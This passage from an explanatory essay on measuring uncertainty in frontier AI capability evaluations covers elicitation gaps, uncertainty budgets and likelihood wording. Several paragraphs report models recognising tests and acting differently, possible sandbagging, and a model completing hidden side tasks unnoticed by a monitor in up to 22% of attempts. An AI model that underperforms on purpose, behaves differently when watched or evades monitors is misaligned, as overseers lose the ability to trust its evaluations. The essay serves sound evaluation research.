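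In September, Anthropic published a direct measurement of this kind of loss. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. According to paddo, Anthropic's benchmark table shows Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Few outside testers can make this comparison, since Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. They can still ask the developer which safeguards were active and report what share of the answers came from a substitute model.

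### Models that notice the test

A model can behave differently during a test only if it can tell the test from ordinary use, and many can. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models tried to distinguish test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best result was equivalent to rating a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, or 95% for agents' transcripts. Guessing would give 50%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six open-weight models and found some trace of the distinction between tests and ordinary use in all of them.

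A model may notice that it is being tested and still produce the same result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites findings that awareness affects safety tests more than ability tests, and that what a model writes about being in a test has little effect on what it does. If those findings hold for newer models, awareness causes more error in reports about how a model tends to behave than in reports about what it can do.

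The direction of the error is also uncertain. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), telling 35 open models that they were being tested helped the weak ones and hurt strong ones trained to follow instructions. The paper also found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs of awareness measures. An evaluator therefore can't use a figure such as the 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 to calculate how many points to add to or subtract from a score.

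The evaluator needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for a model's tendency to act the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Evaluators can estimate it by running the same tasks with more and fewer signs of a test and reporting the difference in behaviour. The model may still recognise the more realistic version as a test, in which case the measured difference will be too small.

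A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no cases. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch one. The system card also describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at carrying out hidden side tasks. On one such test, the model completed the side task without a monitoring model noticing in up to 22% of attempts.

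Evaluators cannot use the scores to calculate a limit on the effect of sandbagging, because deliberate failures would not be random. A report can state separately that its results assume the model was not sandbagging, and list the evidence for that assumption.

### Estimating the gap

Evaluators can measure how a score rises with effort and extend the curve to estimate the score at levels of effort they did not test. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate held, two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would raise the score to about 41%.

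McFadyen and colleagues calculate how steep the curve still is at the largest budget tested:

slope at the limit = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything under 1 point counts as a plateau. By this measure, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the token limit. A test that stops there can't measure how much higher the scores would go with more tokens.

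Extending the curve is risky. In April 2026, AISI expected Claude Mythos Preview to keep improving on its simulated networks beyond 100 million tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues analysed a newer version of the model on one of those networks, The Last Ones, its progress had levelled off before 100 million tokens, without completing every step. A flat curve can also mislead, because it may only reflect a limit in the scaffold. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends checking what each completed run had achieved by a lower budget, which removes luck from the comparison. However, an agent that had known about the lower budget might have worked differently.

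A second team may find abilities that the first one missed. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's experts completed an attack on a hardened browser, while Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If the targets were comparable, Irregular's result understated what the model could do by at least the difference between the two results. But two teams that use similar scaffolds can miss the same abilities.

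An outside team also has to work on the developer's terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Any of the companies could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

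Testing a fine-tuned version of a model, or one without safeguards, gives a more direct estimate of what an attacker could do with the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tried this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that removing safeguards made more difference in larger models. It estimated dangerous ability by multiplying each model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones, which could overstate the danger if the model knew less about the dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning can also fail because the testers had too little data or skill, so a poor result from a fine-tuned model is still not an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

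Developers usually have to guess what resources attackers could have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that the resources used for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The reviewers scored this part of the framework 75%. They wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers would have, and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

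When nobody has measured the gap, experts can estimate it, but they may be too cautious about what models can do. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the length of the software tasks that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a median forecast of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time of the forecast managed about five hours. Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra considered the forecasts much too conservative. Cotra was forecasting progress rather than the elicitation gap, but both require guessing what a model will do under conditions that nobody has tried.

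Evaluators can also compare the original tests of older models with what users achieved with those models after release. These results come from real use, but they arrive too late for the release decision, and people who succeed in using a model for crime seldom publish their results. Older models may also be a poor guide to newer ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller budgets than the later ones did. An evaluator who relied on the older models would have underestimated the gap for the later ones.

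### Tests that are too easy

When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. Better elicitation can't solve this problem because the test has no harder tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks" and would need to develop additional hard tasks.

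METR nevertheless thought the model was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate" leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. The test results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend, but the tests could not have ruled out that the model was well above trend. METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information.

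METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Mythos did particularly well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear and continuous score, although METR thought Mythos's training might have targeted similar tasks. It fell short of experts at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR expected real AI research to depend heavily on that kind of judgement, and again concluded that the model was likely unable to automate projects lasting several weeks.

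METR says in a footnote that another source of information, which it could not disclose, gave it more confidence about the upper bound. Readers therefore know that this source exists, but they can't check an important part of the evidence on the question the June tests had left open. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

A nearly saturated test can also produce a very wide interval. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for that new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail, and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for some of the longest. AISI's estimates for cyber tasks have a similar problem, since only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

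Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0 on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The interval extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it, probably because few of the benchmarks are still hard enough to limit the estimate from above. The interval may also be too narrow, because Anthropic calculated it by repeatedly refitting the index to a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, that method captures only about half of the standard error from the choice of benchmarks.

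Harder tests can reveal a model's limits, but a low score may also reflect the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in testing and what it could do. Anthropic built CoBench from real faults that its engineers had solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at the time, and has to find the cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it can't. Mythos 5.1 also did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have ended its investigations sooner, but doubts that this had a large effect on the score.

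*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's tests now include longer and more open-ended tasks. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models have plenty of room to improve on tasks like this, but their scores depend on the markers' opinions.

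Evidence from inside a company can supplement tests, though the public may not get to see it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more internal information than for its earlier reviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its separate summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) says the model is unlikely to fully automate AI research but adds that this judgment is uncertain. "Unlikely" here does not mean that the model failed a test of this ability.

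### The gap in the invented evaluation

In the invented evaluation, the model fails the developer's tasks about half the time, so the test is not too easy. The developer's problem is the elicitation gap, which it estimates at 0 to 15 percentage points. If the true solve rate with the developer's own methods is 48%, a skilled attacker could get between 48% and 63%, a range that includes the 60% threshold.

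The bottom of the range is zero because the developer's wording and scaffold may already be close to the best available, and because bigger budgets added almost nothing on three of the five benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues tried. The developer sets the top by starting from the gains of about 12 points on the other two benchmarks and adding a little for better prompts and scaffolds. It doesn't add up the gains from every method, since many would help with the same tasks. It gives less weight to the larger gains from repeated submissions because its model could already check whether an attack had worked and retry within the same attempt.

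This range is a judgement, because none of those figures comes from this model or these tasks. Another expert could defend an upper limit of 8 points or 25. The developer should not present the range as a 95% confidence interval when adding the gap to the other errors. The report should name who chose the range, give their reasons and state that the range assumes the model was trying to do well.

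The developer could replace part of the judgement with a measurement. It could run each of the 100 tasks once more with a limit of 50 million tokens, and count how many the model solved within the old limit and how many within the new one. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 each on average, so the experiment might cost about $1,000. If the longer runs added only one or two percentage points, the developer would have a reason to lower the top of the range, but it would still have to guess what a better scaffold or further training could add.

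## Combining the errors in one budget

The developer in the invented evaluation now has a score of 48% and four sources of error. Luck and the choice of tasks contribute 5.7 points, the wording of the prompt 3.0 and the grader 2.0, while the elicitation gap could be from 0 to 15 points. The developer still has to tell readers how likely a skilled attacker is to be able to exceed the 60% threshold. Adding the four figures would overstate the uncertainty, because the errors probably won't all shift the score in the same direction.

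Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for combining errors. In 1977, laboratories had no agreed way to state uncertainty, so the highest international authority on measurement asked for one. A questionnaire went to 32 national laboratories, and 21 replied. Almost all wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed about what it should be. A group of experts settled on a short recommendation in 1980, and a detailed guide followed.

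*Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), is the current edition of the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, usually called the GUM. Under the GUM, a report should list every source of uncertainty and the method used to estimate each one. An uncertainty budget is such a list, together with the size of each uncertainty and the combined total.

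### From an equation to an interval

The evaluator starts with an equation that links the measurand to everything that could noticeably affect its estimate. In the invented evaluation, the measurand is the solve rate that a skilled attacker could get from the model, and the equation is:

attacker's solve rate = measured score + wording correction + grader correction + elicitation gap

The developer's best estimate of both corrections is zero. The developer has no reason to think its wording is better or worse than average, and the grader's mistakes cancelled out in the human check. The corrections stay in the equation because their true values may not be zero.

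Next, the evaluator gives each quantity a standard uncertainty, which is the size of its error expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation calculates this figure statistically from repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a handbook, a manufacturer's specification or an expert's judgement. The method then treats both kinds of figure alike.

JCGM prefers these labels to "random" and "systematic" because the same error can be both. In the invented evaluation, people rechecked 100 attempts. The check has a random error because a different 100 would have given a slightly different result. But if the developer used the check to correct several models' scores, that error would be systematic too, because it would shift all the scores in the same direction.

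Turning a judgement into a standard uncertainty takes a little arithmetic:

- If an expert gives a 95% range and a bell curve is reasonable, divide half the width of the range by 1.96.
- If the expert thinks the true value is as likely to be inside the range as outside it, multiply half the width by 1.48. JCGM's example is a machinist who gives even odds that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long, which implies a standard uncertainty of 0.06 mm.
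- If the expert can give only limits, and no value between them seems likelier than another, divide half the width by √3. This is the uniform distribution.
- If values near the middle seem likelier and values near the limits unlikely, divide half the width by √6 instead.

A figure based on judgement can be as good as one based on data. JCGM notes that a standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from 50 by about 10%. The developer's figure for wording comes from only ten prompts, so an expert with long experience of similar tests might have estimated it equally well.

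The evaluator then combines the figures with the formula for propagating uncertainty:

u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

Here u is the combined standard uncertainty and uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of quantity i. The sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the change in the result when quantity i rises by one unit. The correlation rᵢⱼ, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the errors in quantities i and j move together, and the second sum includes each pair once. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and only the sum of squares remains.

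In the invented evaluation, one more point in any of the four quantities adds one point to the result, so every coefficient is 1. But in Lee and colleagues' example, correcting for the unreliable grader means dividing by 0.60, so the raw score's coefficient is 1/0.60, or about 1.67. An evaluator who can't write down the equation can find a coefficient by changing one quantity and recording how much the result changes.

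Finally, the evaluator multiplies u by a coverage factor to get the expanded uncertainty, which is the distance from the estimate to either end of an interval. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a factor of 2 gives about 95% coverage and a factor of 3 about 99%. JCGM does not call the interval a confidence interval unless every figure used to calculate it comes from a Type A evaluation. "Coverage interval" is a better name for an interval that includes judgement, because readers may assume that a "95% confidence interval" is purely statistical.

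### The completed budget

The developer knows only the limits of the elicitation gap, so it uses the uniform distribution. Half the width of the range is 7.5 points, which gives a standard uncertainty of 7.5/√3, or 4.3 points. The gap also changes the estimate, because if the true value lies between 48% and 63%, then 48% is the lowest possible value, not the best guess. JCGM suggests moving the estimate to the middle of the range in such cases, which here means adding 7.5 points.

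| Source (invented evaluation) | How the developer found it | Change to the estimate | Standard uncertainty | Share of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck and choice of tasks | Type A: 500 attempts in 20 families | None | 5.7 points | 51% |
| Prompt wording | Type A: ten wordings on the previous model | None | 3.0 points | 14% |
| Grader | Type A: 100 rechecked attempts | None | 2.0 points | 6% |
| Elicitation gap | Type B: judged range of 0 to 15 points | +7.5 points | 4.3 points | 29% |
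| Combined | √(5.7² + 3.0² + 2.0² + 4.3²) | 48% becomes 55.5% | 8.0 points | 100% |

The 95% coverage interval runs from roughly 40% to 71%. The 60% threshold is 4.5 points, or 0.56 standard uncertainties, above the estimate. On these assumptions, and with a normal distribution, there is a 29% chance that a skilled attacker could get more than 60% from the model.

Treating all 500 attempts as independent and ignoring the other sources of error gives an interval of 44% to 52%, which lies entirely below the budget's best estimate. Under those assumptions, the chance of a true value above 60% would be practically zero.

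JCGM warns against counting the same error twice. The developer's figure for wording already excludes luck, but some overlap remains because an attacker's gains would come partly from better wording. This overlap hardly matters, since deleting the wording line would lower the combined uncertainty only from 8.0 to 7.4 points.

### When the errors are lopsided

The formula combines only standard deviations, and the 29% assumes that the total error follows a bell curve. The alternative is a Monte Carlo calculation, which ISO/IEC's *Supplement 1* (2008) covers for any equation with a single result, whatever the distributions of its inputs. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, puts the values into the equation and records the result. After perhaps a million repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the coverage interval, and the share above 60% is the chance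 of exceeding the threshold.

For the budget above, this also gives 29% and an interval of 40% to 71%. The uniform distribution is symmetric, and the three bell-shaped errors smooth out its sharp edges.

The two methods differ more when the distribution of the gap is lopsided. Suppose the developer thought small gaps were most likely but could not rule out very large ones. It might use an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and declines with no upper limit. With the same average gap of 7.5 points, the formula gives an interval of 36% to 75% and a 33% chance of exceeding the threshold. The Monte Carlo calculation gives 39% to 79% and 28%. The formula puts both ends of the interval too low, and the error at the upper end matters more because it understates how large the danger could be.

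The formula also works poorly when the equation is far from a straight line. If a model had scored 95%, adding a gap of up to 15 points would give impossible solve rates above 100%, which a Monte Carlo calculation could cap. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a draft amendment to the guide, adds that a strongly curved equation can require correcting the estimate as well as its uncertainty. This could matter for a score adjusted for a poor grader, because the adjustment divides by a small, uncertain number.

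### How much depends on the gap

Sampling has the largest share of u² in the budget. Doubling the number of task families from 20 to 40 would lower the sampling uncertainty from 5.7 to 4.0 points, but it would lower the chance of exceeding the threshold only from 29% to 26%. Changing the judgement about the gap has a much larger effect on that chance, because it moves the estimate as well as widening the interval.

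| Judged range of the gap (invented evaluation) | Estimate | Combined uncertainty | Chance of exceeding 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 48% | 6.7 points | 4% |
| 0 to 8 points | 52% | 7.1 points | 13% |
| 0 to 15 points | 55.5% | 8.0 points | 29% |
| 0 to 25 points | 60.5% | 9.9 points | 52% |
| 0 to 30 points | 63% | 11.0 points | 61% |

Every row uses the same 500 attempts. The model is probably below the threshold if the upper limit is 15 points, and probably above it if the limit is 30. The conclusion changes at 24 points, where the estimate is exactly 60%.

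Better measurement of everything else would not settle whether the model exceeds the 60% threshold. Even if the developer had unlimited tasks and wordings and a perfect grader, and the solve rate with its own methods still came out at 48%, the answer would depend on the gap. The chance of exceeding 60% would be 20% with a gap of 0 to 15 points, because only the top three points of that range would put the solve rate above the threshold, and 60% with a gap of 0 to 30 points.

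The shape of the distribution matters much less than its limits. If the developer thought gaps near the middle of the 0-to-15 range were more likely and used a triangular distribution, the chance would fall only from 29% to 27%. Uncertainty in the wording figure also matters little. That figure is based on ten prompts, so its true value could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6 points, but the chance stays between 28% and 32% across that range.

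When a range set by judgment contributes this much to the total uncertainty, JCGM advises getting more data. For the developer, that means doing the longer runs already proposed or having a second team try to improve the scaffold. The developer should also choose the range before seeing the score. Otherwise, someone who wants to release the model could pick an upper limit that keeps the result below the threshold, and could probably defend that choice.

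### Errors that move together

The second sum in the formula is zero here because the budget's four errors are assumed to be unrelated. Leaving out that sum when errors are correlated can badly distort the result. In an example in the GUM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard puts all ten resistors off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1, or 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as unrelated would give only 0.32 ohms.

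If a developer averages ten safety tests marked by one grader, and the grader's general leniency is uncertain by 2 points, the average is also uncertain by 2 points. Treating the tests' errors as unrelated would understate this uncertainty as 0.6 points. When the developer compares two models, the same assumption can overstate the uncertainty, because a grader that is equally lenient to both adds a bias that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

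Scores that come from the same test questions can also share an error, because an unusual set of questions can affect them all. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) studied a "compliance score" that combines measures of a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness, all calculated from one test sample. To measure the shared error, they drew a new random sample from the test cases 2,000 times and recalculated all three measures on each new sample.

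In simulations of nine scenarios with known true scores, each repeated 1,000 times, intervals that kept the measures together contained the true score 94.1% to 97.1% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Intervals that treated the measures as independent contained it 80.2% to 99.8% of the time. They were too narrow when the measures tended to rise and fall together, and too wide when one tended to rise as another fell.

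The same problem arises when a system has several parts. In one example, Sokolov and colleagues multiplied the scores of two models that made credit decisions about the same 300 people. The correlation between the scores was 0.71.

| Example | Combined score | 95% interval with the correlation | 95% interval without it | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two credit models | 0.827 | 0.787 to 0.867 | 0.796 to 0.857 | 23.6% |
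| Two checks on a simulated AI agent | 0.808 | 0.768 to 0.847 | 0.773 to 0.843 | 11.0% |

If the threshold were 0.79, an evaluator who ignored the correlation would pass the credit system, because the whole interval would be above the threshold. The correct interval includes 0.79, so the evidence is inconclusive. For most thresholds, both intervals would give the same verdict.

An evaluator can estimate in advance how much too narrow the interval will be if correlations between scores are ignored, using the design effect, the same formula used for families of tasks. For an average of equally uncertain scores, m is the number of scores and ρ is their average correlation. With three scores, every correlation may have to be below about 0.05 to keep the interval from being more than 5% too narrow.

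However, the direction of the error is hard to guess. When Sokolov and colleagues tested robustness on the credit data by swapping extreme values between applicants, assuming independence usually made the intervals slightly too wide. When they used random noise instead of swaps in their simulated agent, the same assumption made every interval too narrow, by up to 22%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the correlations for the test being used. These examples involve small statistical models, not language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any scores that share a sample.

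Sokolov and colleagues also propose issuing each score with a certificate like those for calibrated instruments. It would state the model version, test sample, method, correlations, interval, and a deadline for repeating the measurement. For the simulated agent, the deadline is 90 days after issue. An expiry date would suit the elicitation gap because attackers' methods improve after a model's release.

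### Whether a formal budget suits AI evaluation

A correct interval for a compliance score doesn't show whether the score measures anything worth knowing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found serious faults in how the benchmarks measure risk. They want AI researchers to use more measurement theory, but the faults they describe are also reasons to distrust a formal error budget.

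Evaluators have not agreed what they are measuring. The GUM mainly covers well-defined physical quantities that have essentially one value. "The solve rate a skilled attacker could get" has many values, because one attacker may have a free weekend and another may have a large team and six months. The developer's range of 0 to 15 points therefore mixes real differences between attackers with doubt about what a given attacker could achieve, and more testing can reduce only the doubt.

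The GUM recommends defining the quantity as closely as the required accuracy demands. Someone measuring a steel bar to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre has to state the temperature, because steel expands with heat, but someone measuring to the nearest millimetre doesn't. The evaluator gives any remaining vagueness its own line in the budget and, if the quantity depends on a condition, reports a value for each condition. To let other people test its claim, the developer could define its measurand as the solve rate that three experienced testers would reach with a month's work and 200 million tokens per attempt, and give a second estimate for a better-funded team.

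Such definitions are harder to write for a model's tendencies than for its hacking skills. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI systems change, that their behaviour depends on context, and that evaluators can observe many of the properties they care about only indirectly. Perrier therefore proposes developing a formal theory of measurement for AI that draws on psychology as well as metrology, but so far has only outlined it.

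A well-defined measurand may still be a poor measure of danger. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed used isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model, and only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard. They also point out that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

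In the invented evaluation, success on practice systems may not carry over to real companies. A budget can't resolve this doubt, and the JCGM guide does not cover how to use an uncertainty to decide whether a course of action is safe. The developer has no data linking solve rates on its tasks to successful attacks, so adding a line such as "realism, 5 points" would not help. The report should explain the doubt in words, next to the budget.

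Reporting "29%" also risks false precision. A reader may take it for a measured frequency, like the failure rate of a machine, when it depends heavily on one person's choice of 15 points. JCGM accepts probabilities that express a degree of belief, but cautions that the stated coverage of an interval is usually rather uncertain itself. It would be fairer to state the developer's result as "about three in ten, if the gap is no more than 15 points".

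But leaving the gap out is also a judgement about its size. A report that compares 48% directly with a threshold meant for skilled attackers assumes the gap is exactly zero. That assumption is more extreme than any range in the table, and readers can't see it. With the budget, a reader who disagrees with the 15 can at least replace it and redo the sum.

Metrologists disagree about whether uncertainty has to be a number. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January meeting, one group proposed redefining measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains after a measurement. Two thirds of about 450 respondents in a webinar were in favour, but half wanted more justification. JCGM's working groups could not agree, so the draft of their new vocabulary keeps the old, mathematical definition. The proposed definition would suit AI evaluation well, because some of the most important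 doubts are hard to express in percentage points.

The most serious objection to an error budget is that it leaves out errors nobody has thought of. According to the GUM, a budget cannot include an unrecognised systematic effect, and the GUM's measures of uncertainty do not cover blunders in recording or analysing data. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks tested only for known, predefined risks, and just two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A long and careful budget could make readers forget what it omits. For example, the invented budget assumes that the model was trying to do well, and no line in it would change if the model had been sandbagging.

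Evaluators can check a budget for missing sources of error by comparing its predictions with new results. Suppose a second team tested the same model with the same scaffold and token budget, but with its own tasks, wording and grader. Without the gap, each team's score has a standard uncertainty of about 6.7 points, so the two scores should differ by less than 19 points about 95% of the time. A larger difference would suggest that the budget was missing a source. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both teams could have missed the same source.

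A formal budget is therefore most useful for a narrow quantity, such as a solve rate under stated conditions, when most of its lines come from data, and much less useful for a broad claim such as "the model is safe". In *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe current AI risk measurements as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. They expect better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins. JCGM's working group on the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that the GUM's principles could help, but that metrology and AI first need a shared vocabulary.

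### Other ways to report the same errors

A developer that distrusts the combined figure can report the measured errors separately from the one estimated by judgment. In the invented evaluation, the first three lines of the budget give an interval of 35% to 61% for the solve rate with the developer's own methods. The developer would then add that a skilled attacker might gain another 0 to 15 percentage points. This keeps opinion out of the statistics, but many readers will combine the two statements wrongly or not at all.

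The developer could instead report only an upper bound. Adding the largest estimated gap, 15 points, to the top of the measured interval, 61%, gives 76%. The developer then doesn't have to decide how likely each size of gap is. But the bound pessimistically assumes that both values are at the top of their ranges, and it becomes less realistic with each further source of error added this way. It also depends on 15 points being a sound upper limit for the gap.

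A sensitivity table, like the one above for the gap, leaves the uncertain judgement to the reader. It works best when one judgement matters far more than the rest, as it does here. With five uncertain judgements and three values for each, a full table would have 243 rows, and the evaluator would have to choose a few to print.

Engineers often multiply the expected load on a structure such as a bridge by a safety factor and build for the larger figure. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, which treats the failure rate in a test as a lower bound on the risk in use and adds a margin for gaps in coverage and changes in conditions. The size of that margin is hard to choose. In the invented evaluation, any factor above 1.25 would put the 48% score over the threshold, so the choice of factor would decide the result. Engineers can base their factors on long experience of what fails,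 but AI developers have much less experience to draw on. JCGM also distinguishes between estimating an uncertainty and setting a safety limit. A developer can do both, but it should show the margin separately so that readers can tell caution from measurement error. It can do this with a guard band, which is a margin kept between a measured value and a limit.

When a risk estimate multiplies several inputs, the evidence may support only an order of magnitude. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized AI service in a year. They multiply the model's failure rate, the share of relevant requests, the chance of legal action, the number of requests and the average damages, and get about $10,000. The relative errors of the inputs combine, so small uncertainties in each can produce a large uncertainty in the product. If each of the five inputs had a standard uncertainty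 of a factor of three, the standard uncertainty of the result would be a factor of about 12. A range from roughly $1,000 to $100,000 would reflect that uncertainty better than a single figure.

Rough estimates still need checking. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku answered by how common such requests are in real conversations. Their table gives about 1.15% for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content, but their formula gives 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses the order. No interval around the printed figures would have revealed this mistake. Readers can find it because the paper also prints the inputs.

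The developer in the invented evaluation can combine several of these forms. Its report would give the 48% score and the interval of 35% to 61% for its own methods, then the full budget and the table of gaps. Next to these, it would state that the results assume the model was trying, and that nobody has tested how well the tasks predict attacks on real companies.

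## Choosing words for likelihood and for strength of evidence

The budget in the invented evaluation gives a 29% chance that a skilled attacker could get a solve rate above 60% from the model. Many people will read only the report's summary, where the developer may prefer a word to a percentage. A likelihood term is a word, such as "unlikely", that stands for a range of probabilities. It works only if the writer and the reader have the same range in mind, and intelligence analysts found in the 1950s that writers and readers often did not.

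### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account in which Kent asked the members of the office's board, who had agreed on the wording, what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

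*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) argues for giving a few expressions of likelihood fixed odds. The essay opens with an officer describing aerial photographs of an airfield. The officer says that the longest runway is 10,000 feet, that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and that the country could possibly turn it into a strategic base. Anyone with the photographs can check the runway's length. Somebody knows whether the airfield is military, but the officer doesn't. Whether it will become a strategic base depends on a decision that perhaps nobody has made yet.

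Kent gave each expression a central value and a margin. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10, "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. He would have described the invented result of 29% as "probably not". He kept "possible" for events that analysts could not assign odds to. OpenAI used "cannot rule out" in roughly the same way in August 2026.

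The CIA's later editors noted that Kent's efforts to put numbers on judgements "did not prevail", and official scales with numbers came decades later. Yet the agency had evidence that people interpreted words for likelihood differently. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed how people understood these words and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on others.

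### Three official scales

US analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which has included a table of probabilities since 2015. British analysts use the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, set out its current scale in a 2010 guidance note.

| US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
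|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
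| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The IPCC also allows "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%, "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, and "extremely likely" for 95–100%.

The US ranges meet at their edges, so an analyst with an estimate of exactly 20% can choose between two terms. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an estimate of 22% has no term. Most of the IPCC's ranges lie inside one another. For example, an event with a 0.5% chance is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely, so a writer who wants to be informative has to use the term with the narrowest range that fits.

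The invented result of 29% is "unlikely" on all three scales. But it depends on the developer's judgement that the elicitation gap is between 0 and 15 points, and the scales agree less well for other ranges:

| Judged gap (invented evaluation) | Chance of exceeding 60% | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
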